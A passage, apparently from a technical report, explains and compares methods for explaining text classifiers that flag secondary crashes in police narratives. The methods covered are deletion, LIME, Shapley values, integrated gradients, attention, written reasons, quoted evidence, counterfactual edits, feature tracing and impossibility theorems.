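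*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 methods as combinations of three choices: how to remove an input (including which filler to use), which output to study, and how to summarise the effect. Some choices don't matter much. In the example, measuring log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], instead of probability would have changed Q's share of the Shapley total from 37.5% to 39%.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every method of this kind depends on assumptions and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. The audit trail is the natural place for an agency to record these assumptions, because an auditor who finds a stored score of 0.15 for "the queue" can't interpret it without knowing that the analyst used "traffic" as the filler.

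### Gradients and integrated gradients

An agency with its own copy of a model can compute gradients, which measure how fast the model's output changes when one of its input numbers changes slightly. RoBERTa represents each word as 768 numbers, and one pass back through the network produces the gradients for every word's numbers.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how a plain gradient can mislead. In its example, an output rises from 0 to 1 as an input x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. When x is 2, the gradient is zero because a slight change in x doesn't affect the output, even though moving x from 0 to 2 produced the entire output. A classifier that is almost certain of its answer can behave similarly, so that small changes to "queue" hardly affect the output even though the word was decisive.

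Their solution, integrated gradients, is to travel in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x, and average the gradients along the way:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the model's output, and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the plateau example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so multiplying them gives a score of 1, the correct value. For text, the analyst adds up the scores of all the numbers that represent a word to get that word's score.

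The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over steps along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of that difference, and they advise developers to check the total. They needed 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation model.

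The baseline is again a choice. For text, one option is a list of zeros for every word, which does not correspond to any real text. The justification is that training tends to give unimportant words small numbers, so zero represents no importance at all. For generative models, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) instead starts from the numbers for an end-of-text marker and takes 20 steps.

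Even with the same baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is 0 for both, and the actual values are 1 and 3. The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one along the straight line from the baseline to the actual values, while Shapley values give each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

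### Attention weights

The attention step in a transformer already produces numbers that look like importance scores, the weights that set how much word i takes from each word j:

weight on word j = softmax of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

The network calculates the lists qᵢ and kⱼ, each d numbers long, from the two words, using parameters it learned in training. Softmax turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. An analyst with access to the model can read off the weights after a single run. *Can Attention Be Used to Explain EHR-Based Mortality Prediction Tasks* (2023), a study of stroke patients, treats inputs with higher weights as more influential.

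Using attention weights as importance scores has practical problems. The standard RoBERTa model has 144 sets of weights, twelve in each of its twelve layers, so the analyst has to pick some or combine them. The weights can't be negative, so they can't show that a word counted against the category. And by the later layers, the list of numbers for "queue" already contains information from the words around it.

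A debate about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions began in 2019. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based scores, and that very different weights could produce equivalent predictions. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) found that the highest-weighted item often affected the result more than a lower-weighted one, but in many cases had little effect.

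Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention was not meaningless. According to *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), they had difficulty training a model to use very different weights, and success depended on the task. A simpler network also performed significantly better with the learned weights than without them. However, on some datasets a model that weighted all words equally did about as well as the original, so attention could hardly have explained those results.

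Much of this evidence comes from older networks that read text in sequence. Transformers have many more layers of attention, which makes the weights harder to interpret. The weights may carry some information, but deleting a word tests its effect directly. Testing a short narrative this way takes only a few seconds with an agency's own copy of RoBERTa.

### When only a label comes back

Because the supplier keeps the parameters, an agency that rents a model can't calculate gradients or read attention weights, but it can still submit altered texts to the model.

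| Method | Access needed | Typical work for the 16-word example | If the service returns only a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Outputs | 17 runs | Shows which deletions change the label |
| LIME | Outputs | 1,000 to 5,000 runs | Possible, but less precise |
| Shapley values | Outputs | 65,536 runs, or about 1,000 for an estimate | Possible, but less precise |
| Integrated gradients | Parameters | 20 to 300 gradient calculations | Impossible |
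| Attention weights | Internal values | One run | Impossible |

Jev, the commercial service that Rafe and Das tested, returns a probability for every option, so all the methods that need only outputs would work with it. General chatbots calculate a probability for each piece of text before producing it, but only some services let customers see the logarithms of these probabilities, or "logprobs".

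In January 2026, a developer reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the two models returned no log probabilities when the answer had to be in a fixed format, even with reasoning switched off. The developer wanted to use log probabilities as a confidence measure for classification. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reproduces an error message stating that reasoning models do not support them. A Google customer made a similar complaint in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, although an older Gemini model had worked. These are individual users' reports about models that newer ones have since overtaken, so an agency would need to test the service it plans to use.

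Scores calculated from labels alone lose much of the information in the probabilities. Suppose the invented classifier returns YES when the probability is above 0.5, so only the full narrative gets a YES. If YES counts as 1 and NO as 0, Q and C each have a Shapley value of 0.5, and the scores don't show that C mattered more. If the analyst replaces "the queue" with "traffic", the text with only C also gets a YES. Q's value then falls to 0 and C's rises to 1, so the credit given to "the queue" depends on the choice of filler.

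An analyst can try to recover a numerical score by turning on random variation, submitting each text repeatedly and calculating the share of YES answers. With 20 repeats, the estimate for a true probability of 0.5 could easily fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and the method takes 20 times as many model runs. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) describes another method, asking the model to rate how likely each category is. However, the rating is generated text, and the words that change it may not be the ones that change the label.

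*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) measures how similar the model's new answer is to its original one. The method was developed for summaries and answers to questions, and some versions gave results close to those from real probabilities. It would add little for a classifier that returns only YES or NO. If the model also writes a sentence of explanation, a change in wording could lower the similarity even when the label stays the same.

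### Adapting the methods to prompted models and long texts

These calculations are expensive with prompted models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, estimate that explaining 50 texts with LIME takes 50,000 queries, which would cost more than $100 on the 2024 model GPT-4o. At the same price per text, explaining the 428 narratives that RoBERTa flagged in Kentucky's test would cost about $850. Explaining only flagged records is therefore affordable, but explaining all five million narratives in the Texas database is not.

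They explain a cheaper model instead. They first check on a sample of texts that explanations from the two models perform about equally well, then use the cheaper model's explanation only for texts that both models label the same way. By their measure, this gave more than 90% of the fidelity of explaining the original model directly, for about 11% of the cost. But the two models can flag a narrative for different reasons, one because of the word "earlier" and the other because the sentence links the queue to the crash. An agency that must describe the procedure it "actually applied" to a driver, as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires, would take a risk by describing another model.

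Random variation causes a different problem, because the Shapley calculation uses each variant several times and may get a different answer each time. Naudot and colleagues prove that the scores may then fail to add up to the correct total. Running each variant once and reusing the stored answer corrects the total, but the scores still depend on one set of random draws, and another set could give different scores.

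For long documents, the simplest way to reduce queries is to score larger pieces of text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues score sentences first, then break the most important ones into phrases or words. They also use methods whose query count grows in proportion to the number of pieces. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets the analyst decide which words to group. This suits the running example, in which "an earlier crash" means more than its three words do separately. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses earlier results to choose which variant to try next.

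*Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for scoring words in long documents, such as a 6,000-word contract. Ordinary LIME with 1,000 variants has far too little data to estimate 6,000 scores, so noise hides the few words that matter. The new method uses a small model to narrow the search to certain paragraphs and then to certain sentences. It then varies only the words in those sentences, keeping the rest of the document fixed, and runs the large model that the agency wants to explain. In the paper's tests, deleting the words that the new method ranked highest often changed the model's answers, while deleting the words that ordinary LIME ranked highest did not. A nuclear event report could be long enough to need this method, but a police narrative of a few dozen words is not.

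None of these speedups changes how the scores treat an effect that needs two phrases. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) searches for combinations directly. It hides random sets of words, trains a series of small decision trees to predict the language model's output, and extracts the important combinations from the trees. It needs about a tenth as many queries as the group's earlier method, *SPEX* (2025), and works on movie reviews of 256 to 512 words. In the example, it could list Q and C as a pair, so the analyst would not have to divide the 0.40 between them.

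### From single records to the whole model

Auditors and statistics offices want to know what a classifier relies on across thousands of records. A common approach is to score the words in many narratives and average the scores. *Sequential Interpretability* (2020) gives a formula for deletion scores that averages the relative change over a collection. Many charts of "the most important words" show averages of this kind.

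Averaging a word's scores can hide how its effect changes with context. Suppose "queue" raises the probability of a secondary crash by 0.30 in 80 narratives and lowers it by 0.20 in 20 narratives that contain "no queue". Its average score is 0.20, or 0.28 if the analyst ignores plus and minus signs, which is common. Either average makes "queue" look as if it simply points towards a secondary crash, and neither shows that the classifier handles "no" correctly.

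A chart with one bar per word also loses word order. "Unit 2 struck Unit 1" and "Unit 1 struck Unit 2" contain the same words, so the chart cannot show who hit whom. A transformer that uses word order and a word-count classifier that ignores it could produce nearly the same chart.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing a reviewer a few complete records that together cover the words that matter most across the collection. Each word stays in its sentence, so a reviewer would see "no queue" as the officer wrote it. A small selection can still miss rare classifier behavior, such as how it treats police pursuits. Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that words with a large effect on one record may matter little to the model as a whole, and vice versa.

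Another option is to make the same change to many records and average the effect. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Narratives to Probabilistic Reasoning*, fine-tuned a small language model to identify drivers' hazardous actions in Michigan crashes. When they changed the records so that one driver was distracted, the model gave a much higher probability to "general unsafe driving". When they made a driver a teenager, it gave higher probabilities to speeding and failing to stop in time. These shifts in probability show how the model responds to those details and are not evidence of how distraction or youth affects driving.

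### What the scores do well

The strongest evidence for these methods comes from cases in which they exposed a classifier's reliance on irrelevant words. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It correctly classified 94% of messages it had not seen, an accuracy most people would accept. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier would probably have failed on messages from other sources.

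Sundararajan and colleagues found something similar using integrated gradients. Their model sorted questions by the type of answer they needed, and it had learned to treat the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In crash data, the equivalent might be an officer's name or a standard phrase that one police force adds to every report.

The scores don't have to be exact to lead to discoveries like these. An analyst who suspects a word can easily test it directly by removing it from every record and counting how many labels change. Good precision and recall on test data can't rule out reliance on an accidental pattern, because the test data may contain the same pattern.

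Finding nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence than finding something, because the methods can score only what the analyst varies. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that removing patches of an image can't explain a model that recognises old photographs by their overall brown tint. Deleting words one at a time would likewise miss a classifier's reliance on capital letters, because the rest of the text stays in capitals.

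Methods that need only outputs also work on almost any classifier. An agency could use one such method to compare RoBERTa, a prompted model and a keyword list on the same narratives, and keep using it after replacing one of them.

A reviewer can use word-importance scores to decide where to start reading a flagged record. This saves little time on a 16-word narrative. In an event report of several thousand words, highlighting the right paragraph could save a lot of time, as long as the reviewer bases the decision on what the paragraph says and reads further if it doesn't support the label.

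## How written reasons, quoted evidence and test edits work

With word-importance scores, the reviewer has to work out what the highlighted words mean together. A prompted language model can instead write a sentence explaining the label, quote a passage as evidence, or suggest an edit to the narrative that would reverse the label. An agency can get all three from a commercial service that does not disclose its model's parameters. The agency can check a quoted passage or a suggested edit by running the classifier again, but it has no equally simple way to check a written explanation.

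### Written reasons

Each piece of text a language model generates depends on the prompt and on everything it has generated so far. Zhang and Chen's prompt asked for the explanation last, so in the example the model had already written "YES" when it began the explanation, and the explanation cannot have influenced the answer. If the answer had been NO, the model would most likely have written an equally fluent reason for it, perhaps that the officer did not say when the earlier crash happened.

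The Kentucky prompt told the model to answer NO, with a probability near 0.5, whenever it found no definite causal link, so a stored value of 0.5 may show only that the model followed this instruction. An agency should specify whether the probability is the chance of a secondary crash or the chance that the answer is right, since a confident NO would score close to 0 under the first definition and close to 1 under the second.

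The prompt can instead ask for the reason before the label. If x is the narrative, y the label and z the reason, the two orders are:

- **Label first:** x → y, then (x, y) → z
- **Reason first:** x → z, then (x, z) → y

Sun calls these predict-then-explain and explain-then-predict. When the reason comes first, it sometimes affects the label. In *GTA* (2025), the small model Qwen3 4B sorted BBC news stories with 80.4% accuracy when it answered directly and 90.0% when it reasoned first.

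Even so, a reason can come before the label without causing it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five small models four sets of yes/no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. On three of the four sets, they could usually predict the final answer from the model's internal numbers just before it began to reason. The exception was logical deduction, where the answer was much harder to predict in advance and reasoning improved accuracy the most. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 model-task combinations.

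Labelling a 16-word narrative takes little deduction, so the model's YES may well be determined before it writes anything. An agency can partly check this by running the same narratives with the reason first and then with the label first, and counting how many labels change. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) makes this comparison for models that work with images.

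The layout of the output can also hide the order in which a model generated its reasoning and its label. DeepSeek-R1, one of the Kentucky models, generates long working before its answer. The short explanation that the agency stores still comes after the label, and is at best a summary of that working. RoBERTa writes no reasons at all. If an agency asks a chatbot to explain RoBERTa's label, the explanation comes from a model that had no part in producing the label.

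Written reasons suit the analyst, who can check one against the narrative in seconds. At best, the reason points to a link that a tired reader would have missed, and the analyst confirms the link and bases the decision on it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that written reasons also help an observer predict a model's answers to related questions.

### Quoted evidence

A quotation gives the agency something it can check mechanically:

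1. The prompt tells the model to return a label and the exact words in the narrative that support it.
2. Ordinary software searches the narrative for those words and rejects any quotation it can't find.
3. The classifier labels the quoted words alone, in a new session that doesn't contain its earlier answer.
4. The classifier labels the narrative with the quoted words removed.

For the example, the model might return YES and quote "the queue from an earlier crash". The search finds the phrase. The agency then submits those six words alone, followed by "Unit 2 failed to slow for and struck Unit 1." The two results together suggest how far the label depended on the quotation:

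| Quoted words alone | Rest of the narrative | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| YES | NO | The quoted words are enough for the label, and the label depends on them |
| NO | NO | The label depends on the quoted words, but the classifier also needs their context |
| YES | YES | The officer gave the same information elsewhere, or the classifier is responding to something both parts share, such as capital letters |
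| NO | YES | The label did not depend on the quoted words |

If both parts get a YES, the agency can put everything in lower case and try again. Both parts will probably get a NO if the prompt is as strict as Kentucky's, because six words about a queue do not describe a collision. As with word deletion, the fragments' broken grammar may also affect the result.

The search in step 2 shows only that the words are in the record. If another officer writes, "There was no queue from an earlier crash," a model could quote "queue from an earlier crash" and pass. Quotations with gaps are riskier. From "Unit 2 stopped in time, but Unit 3 struck Unit 1", a model could take "Unit 2 … struck Unit 1", which blames the wrong driver.

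Current models copy text well but often quote too little to fully support their claims. In *Verifiable by Construction*, a medical study by a different team from the Kentucky one, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 questions about treatment guidelines and required a quotation for every claim. Their software accepted exact copies, copies with small formatting differences, and copies with an ellipsis in the middle. Claude Opus 5 supplied an acceptable quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but a second language model rated only 37.1% as fully supported. Most of the others had partial support. A fresh search of the same guidelines raised the figure to 85.1%, so better passages were usually available. GPT-5.4 reached 75.6% full support without the extra search.

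A crash label needs less support than a medical claim, but quoted evidence can still support the label without being sufficient for it. For example, "an earlier crash" supports the label "secondary crash", but the narrative must also link that crash to the collision. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), which concerns classifiers of human rights judgments, scores support and sufficiency separately for this reason.

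Quotations could serve the analyst, the auditor and the driver. An auditor can run the search on every stored record in minutes and find each invented quotation. Quotations would help the driver most when the file is long, the model finds the decisive sentence, an official reads it in context, and the agency's letter repeats it. The driver can then dispute what the officer wrote.

### Counterfactual edits

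A counterfactual edit tests a label by changing the narrative. Software can generate candidates by deleting or replacing key words in turn, or a language model can write them. The classifier then labels each candidate in a new session. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, call an edit valid if it changes the label and minimal if no smaller edit would do so. The smallest valid edit x′ is the solution to:

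minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here f(x) is the label for text x, and d is a measure of the distance between two texts. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, measure closeness as 1 minus the number of edits divided by the length of the longer text. Counting in words, and with invented labels, four edits to the example compare like this:

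| Edited narrative | Closeness | New label |
|---|---|---|
| "Unit 2 failed to slow for the queue and struck Unit 1." | 0.75 | NO |
| "… for the queue from an earlier breakdown and struck Unit 1." | 0.94 | NO |
| "… for the queue from an earlier incident and struck Unit 1." | 0.94 | YES |
| "… for the queue from an earlier cash and struck Unit 1." | 0.94 | NO |

The "cash" edit changes the fewest letters, but it's a typing error, so the driver learns nothing about the crash from it. An edit meant for the driver must also be realistic, meaning that an officer could have written the new text about a real event. The "breakdown" edit is realistic. The "cash" edit would still interest an auditor because it shows that one missing letter can hide a secondary crash.

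Based on the edit in the first row, the agency can write, "Without the mention of an earlier crash, the classifier would not have flagged this record." This is true of that model version and prompt if repeated runs give the same answer. It doesn't mean the mention was the only factor, because deleting "failed to slow" might also have changed the label. It also doesn't show that an earlier crash took place.

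Language models do not reliably predict which edits would change their own labels. Mayne and colleagues tested seven models on tables of data turned into sentences, which let them calculate the smallest edit exactly. When asked only for a change that would reverse the prediction, the models nearly always succeeded but made far larger changes than necessary. To get a house valued above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the biggest house the data allowed in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest possible change, the models usually changed too little. On the income data, the share of edits that reversed the prediction fell from 97% to 36%.

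Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten models on film reviews and pairs of sentences. They found that larger models were better at editing a text to change the label they had given it, with success rising by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. Asking a model to identify its reasons before editing made the edits more convincing, because they were smaller and closer to the evidence that people had marked, but less faithful, because they changed the label less often.

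An agency can test edits on the classifier instead of trusting these predictions. It can have a language model propose 20 edits, run the classifier on each, and keep the smallest realistic one that changes the label. This is most useful to a driver or company that wants to contest a flag, because the edit identifies a fact to dispute, which here is whether an earlier crash caused the queue. An auditor could also make the same edit to all 428 narratives that RoBERTa flagged and count how often the label stays the same.

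### Similar past cases

Officials often justify a decision by comparing it with earlier ones, and software can find the comparisons. It turns each narrative into a list of numbers, as RoBERTa does, and measures how closely two lists a and b point in the same direction:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A value of 1 means the same direction. The software then shows the reviewer the most similar past narratives, with the labels people gave them.

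Cases with similar wording can have different labels. The closest match to the example might be "Unit 2 failed to slow for the queue from roadworks and struck Unit 1", which is not a secondary crash because roadworks caused the queue. "Unit 4 ran into traffic backed up behind a wreck" is a secondary crash but shares few words with the example. Showing the nearest case with each label helps the analyst see which facts the decision depends on.

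The retrieved cases usually don't explain why the classifier output YES. RoBERTa may not have been trained on them, and a prompted model doesn't receive them unless the agency puts them in the prompt. If the agency instead assigns the label by a majority vote of the five nearest cases, those cases determine the label, although the similarity measure used to find them may be opaque.

This method is best for an analyst who wants to treat like cases alike, especially in categories that require judgement. An auditor could use it to find near-identical narratives with different labels. Showing past cases to the driver is harder, because narratives contain other people's names. The collection also needs labels that people have checked, or old classifier errors will look like precedents.

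### Working out what a label covers

An agency may have a classifier with no documentation. *Label Forensics* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) infers what each label covers by submitting sentences and observing only the labels the classifier returns.

Their program starts from WordNet, a database that links general words to more specific ones. A language model writes a sentence for each word, and the program groups the sentences by the label they receive. It then turns each sentence into numbers, adds random noise and turns the result back into text. Sentences that keep their label despite a lot of noise are probably typical of that label. The program selects a varied set of these sentences, and a language model suggests a short description. Another model checks whether the selected sentences imply that description.

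On five public classifiers, about 92% of newly generated sentences received the intended label. The program can therefore find text that a classifier assigns to a label, but its descriptions varied in quality. For an emotion classifier's "joy" label, the description was "joy, cheerfulness", but for legitimate email it was "brightness, cleanliness", which would not help anyone audit a spam filter.

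Du and colleagues also examined an undocumented classifier from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They concluded that it separated negative from positive text. The example sentences fit that conclusion, but the numerical match was weak. The label they took to be negative had a similarity of 0.36 to the "very negative" label in a known classifier and 0.31 to the label for legitimate email in another.

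For a vendor's secondary-crash label, an agency would do better to start from real narratives, because few sentences built from dictionary words would describe a crash. At best, an auditor would discover that the label covers crashes in any queue, whatever caused the queue. Users of the statistics would want to know that too, because the published count would then measure something other than secondary crashes. The method cannot explain the flag on Unit 2 because it describes labels, not individual decisions.

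### Tracing features inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal values can look for features, which are patterns in those values that tend to appear with one idea. A common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild the values from a few features at a time. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) applied one to a classifier of news topics. For each word or fragment, the autoencoder rebuilt 768 values from eight of 6,144 possible features. One feature appeared with sports statistics, and articles that contained it nearly always got the label "Sports".

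To explain one classification, an analyst can switch off a feature and see whether the label changes. In the example, a "previous crash" feature might be active at the word "earlier". If switching it off turns YES into NO, the label depended on it. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) uses this test on text classifiers. Finding the features requires roughly 10,000 to 100,000 example sentences, so Kentucky's 14,885 training narratives would be just enough.

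The tools aren't ready for a busy office. Kerrigan and colleagues gave their tool to five doctoral students who already worked on explaining models. Most of the students wanted to see every feature active in one text, which the tool didn't show, and some doubted that the features were good enough to rely on.

For larger models, researchers at the AI company Anthropic draw attribution graphs, which trace how features lead to one another and to the output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a "Texas" feature leading to "Austin". When they replaced it with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the model was using the intermediate step. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also describe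 a simplified copy of the model, and Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, note that each one takes a lot of human effort.

A newer method produces explanations in English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe a set of internal numbers and another to rebuild the numbers from the description. The description is judged by how accurate the rebuild is. Šekrst and Geld object that a description can contain enough information to identify an internal state and still be wrong about what that state does. The descriptions sometimes invent details of the input, and *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that further training does not make this rarer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) advises reading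 them for themes and confirming findings by other means, and warns that the method is expensive to train and run.

All of these methods need access to the model's parameters. An agency could use them on its own copy of RoBERTa or an open language model, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) offers free software that draws attribution graphs for popular open models. Only the supplier can use these methods on a closed commercial model.

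The methods best suit an auditor with technical staff who suspects that a classifier has learned something it shouldn't have, while the driver of Unit 2 would gain little from a diagram of features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English messages. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker, which led the team to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the replies. An auditor might similarly detect that a crash classifier relied on capital letters by finding a feature that was active in every narrative from certain police forces.

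## What has been proved about the limits of explanations

Even correctly calculated word-importance scores may not be enough to answer a simple question. Classifiers A and B in the table below are both invented. Classifier A is the one from the Shapley example, where Q stands for "the queue" and C for "an earlier crash".

| Phrases present | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
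| Q only | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| C only | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A phrase's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over every order in which the phrases can be put back. In classifier A, the Shapley values are 0.30 for Q and 0.50 for C. Classifier B has the same Shapley values, because Q adds 0.30 and C adds 0.50 in either order.

Suppose both classifiers return YES when the probability is above 0.50, and the driver of Unit 2 asks whether the flag would have disappeared if the officer had not mentioned a queue. Without "the queue", A's probability falls to 0.40 and its label becomes NO, while B's falls only to 0.60 and its label stays YES. The scores, the starting probability of 0.10 and the final probability of 0.90 are the same for both classifiers, so an analyst who has only these can't tell the driver which answer is right.

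The analyst can settle the question by deleting the phrase and running the classifier once more. If LIME weighted the variants equally, it would again give 0.30 and 0.50 for both classifiers, but its formula would fit B exactly and miss each of A's four probabilities by 0.10. Reporting the fit, as Ribeiro and colleagues suggested, would at least warn the analyst that A's scores are incomplete.

### The impossibility theorem

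Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that the problem goes far beyond one pair of classifiers. Their theorem covers scoring methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores account for the whole change in output from the baseline, the property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy.
- **Linearity:** if one model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the sums of their scores.

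SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the inputs are continuous numbers and that the type of model is moderately rich, which roughly means it can take almost any shape near one record and a different shape further away. Neural networks easily meet the second condition.

Suppose someone wants to use the scores to choose between two claims about the model's behaviour near a record, for example that a slight increase in one input raises the output, or that it lowers it. By the theorem, no rule for reading the scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing. A coin toss accepts a true claim half the time and rejects a false one half the time, so the two rates add up to 1. For any rule based on the scores, there are models for which the sum is no higher than 1.

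A model with a single input shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose it predicts the chance of a serious injury from a vehicle's speed, and returns 0.20 at the baseline of 30 mph and 0.80 at the recorded speed of 60 mph. Completeness requires the score for speed to equal the difference, 0.60, regardless of the model's outputs between those speeds. One model's output might rise steadily, while another's might climb to 0.85 at 55 mph and then fall to 0.80 at 60. A speed slightly above 60 mph would raise the first model's output and lower the second's, yet speed gets a score of 0.60 in both. The proof uses linearity to extend this argument to models with many inputs.

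The theorem applies most directly to integrated gradients on a model such as RoBERTa, which turns each word into continuous numbers. Deleting whole words is different because each word is either present or absent, but the example of classifiers A and B shows the same limit without continuous inputs. The theorem doesn't cover deletion scores or LIME in its standard form, because neither is complete. This doesn't prove that they work, since 16 deletion scores can't describe all 65,536 combinations of 16 words any better than 16 Shapley values can.

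This result also does not rule out finding the answer by other means. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that, once a user has defined the task, running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs can do better than many elaborate scoring methods.

The theorem shows that no complete and linear method can succeed on every model. It doesn't estimate how often such a method fails on the models people actually use. Classifier A was designed to have a large effect that requires both phrases. A copy of RoBERTa trained on Kentucky narratives might behave like A on most records, or like B on nearly all of them, and only tests on real narratives can show which. Bilodeau and colleagues ran their experiments on tabular data and images, so their results don't settle the question for text.

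### When an explanation rules anything out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask what an outsider learns about a model from one explanation. Someone who sees only a label knows that the classifier is one of the many functions that would return it. An explanation narrows the field to functions that would also have produced the same explanation. It is informative, on their definition, if the remaining group is less complex than the group before. They measure complexity by how well a group of functions F can match random labels:

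Rₙ(F) = average of [largest value, over all f in F, of (1/n) × (σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ))]

The x's are n records drawn at random, and each σ is set to +1 or −1 by a coin toss. If the functions return values between −1 and 1, a group that can match every pattern of coin tosses scores 1, and a group with only one function scores 0.

The definition shows that a faithful explanation is not necessarily worth having. "The classifier flagged this record because it flagged it" is perfectly faithful, but it does not rule out any function the classifier might be computing.

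Günther and colleagues then prove that several popular explanations are uninformative when the model could be any member of a large family. This holds for gradients and counterfactuals when we know only that the function is differentiable, and for SHAP when we know only that the model is a decision tree of some depth. The SHAP scores for one record depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one value with the record, so a deep enough tree can match any labels on other records without changing those scores. This result is surprising because SHAP uses the model's outputs on a wide range of inputs.

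The same explanations become informative for simple models, such as trees of limited depth or functions whose gradients change slowly. Gradient explanations can also become informative if the gradients are bounded and the explanations are guaranteed to hold throughout a neighbourhood of the record. An agency could approximate this guarantee by rewording a narrative in ten ways and reporting whether the scores stayed much the same, although this would not prove that they would stay the same under other rewordings.

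Günther and colleagues conclude from these results that local explanations are meaningless unless the developer also vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability. That holds for anyone who wants to infer a classifier's general behaviour from a few explanations, but it is too strong for the driver of Unit 2. The definition measures what an explanation establishes about other narratives, and learning that the label changes without "from an earlier crash" establishes nothing certain about them. The driver, however, asked about only one narrative and got a correct answer. Günther and colleagues also doubt that current local methods could satisfy Article 86 of the AI Act. That would matter less on the narrow reading of the article, under which an official explains the decision from the narrative.

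### Rankings, zeros and long documents

Other proofs concern particular ways of using the scores. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when inputs tend to occur together, no method of ranking them can always be faithful to each model, stable across equally accurate models, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of inputs. Suppose officers nearly always write "queue" and "stopped traffic" in the same narratives. An agency that fine-tunes RoBERTa twice could get two equally accurate models, one of which depends more on "queue" and the other more on "stopped traffic". A faithful ranking would put a different phrase first for each model, so it would not be stable. Declaring a tie avoids this conflict but leaves the ranking incomplete. The proof-checking program Lean has verified the core proof, which is four lines long.

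An agency that retrains its classifier every year could therefore see a new word at the top of its chart even if accuracy and the way officers write stayed the same. Scoring the two phrases as a group, or reporting them as tied, would avoid showing readers a ranking that the next model might reverse.

A score of zero also needs careful interpretation. *Null importance* (2026) shows that its meaning depends on what the analyst measures when inputs are missing, and that positive and negative contributions to a Shapley value can cancel. If "the queue" added 0.20 to the probability on its own but subtracted 0.20 when "an earlier crash" was present, its Shapley value would be zero, but deleting it from the full narrative would raise the probability by 0.20. *Explainability is NOT a Game* argues that Shapley values can rank inputs that are irrelevant to a prediction above relevant ones.

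For long documents, the number of times the classifier is run also limits how reliably an explanation can identify the important words. *The Query Channel* (2026) treats hiding words and observing the output as a communication channel that carries a limited amount of information per run. If identifying the important words takes more information than all the runs can carry, no method can do it reliably, even when a simple explanation exists.

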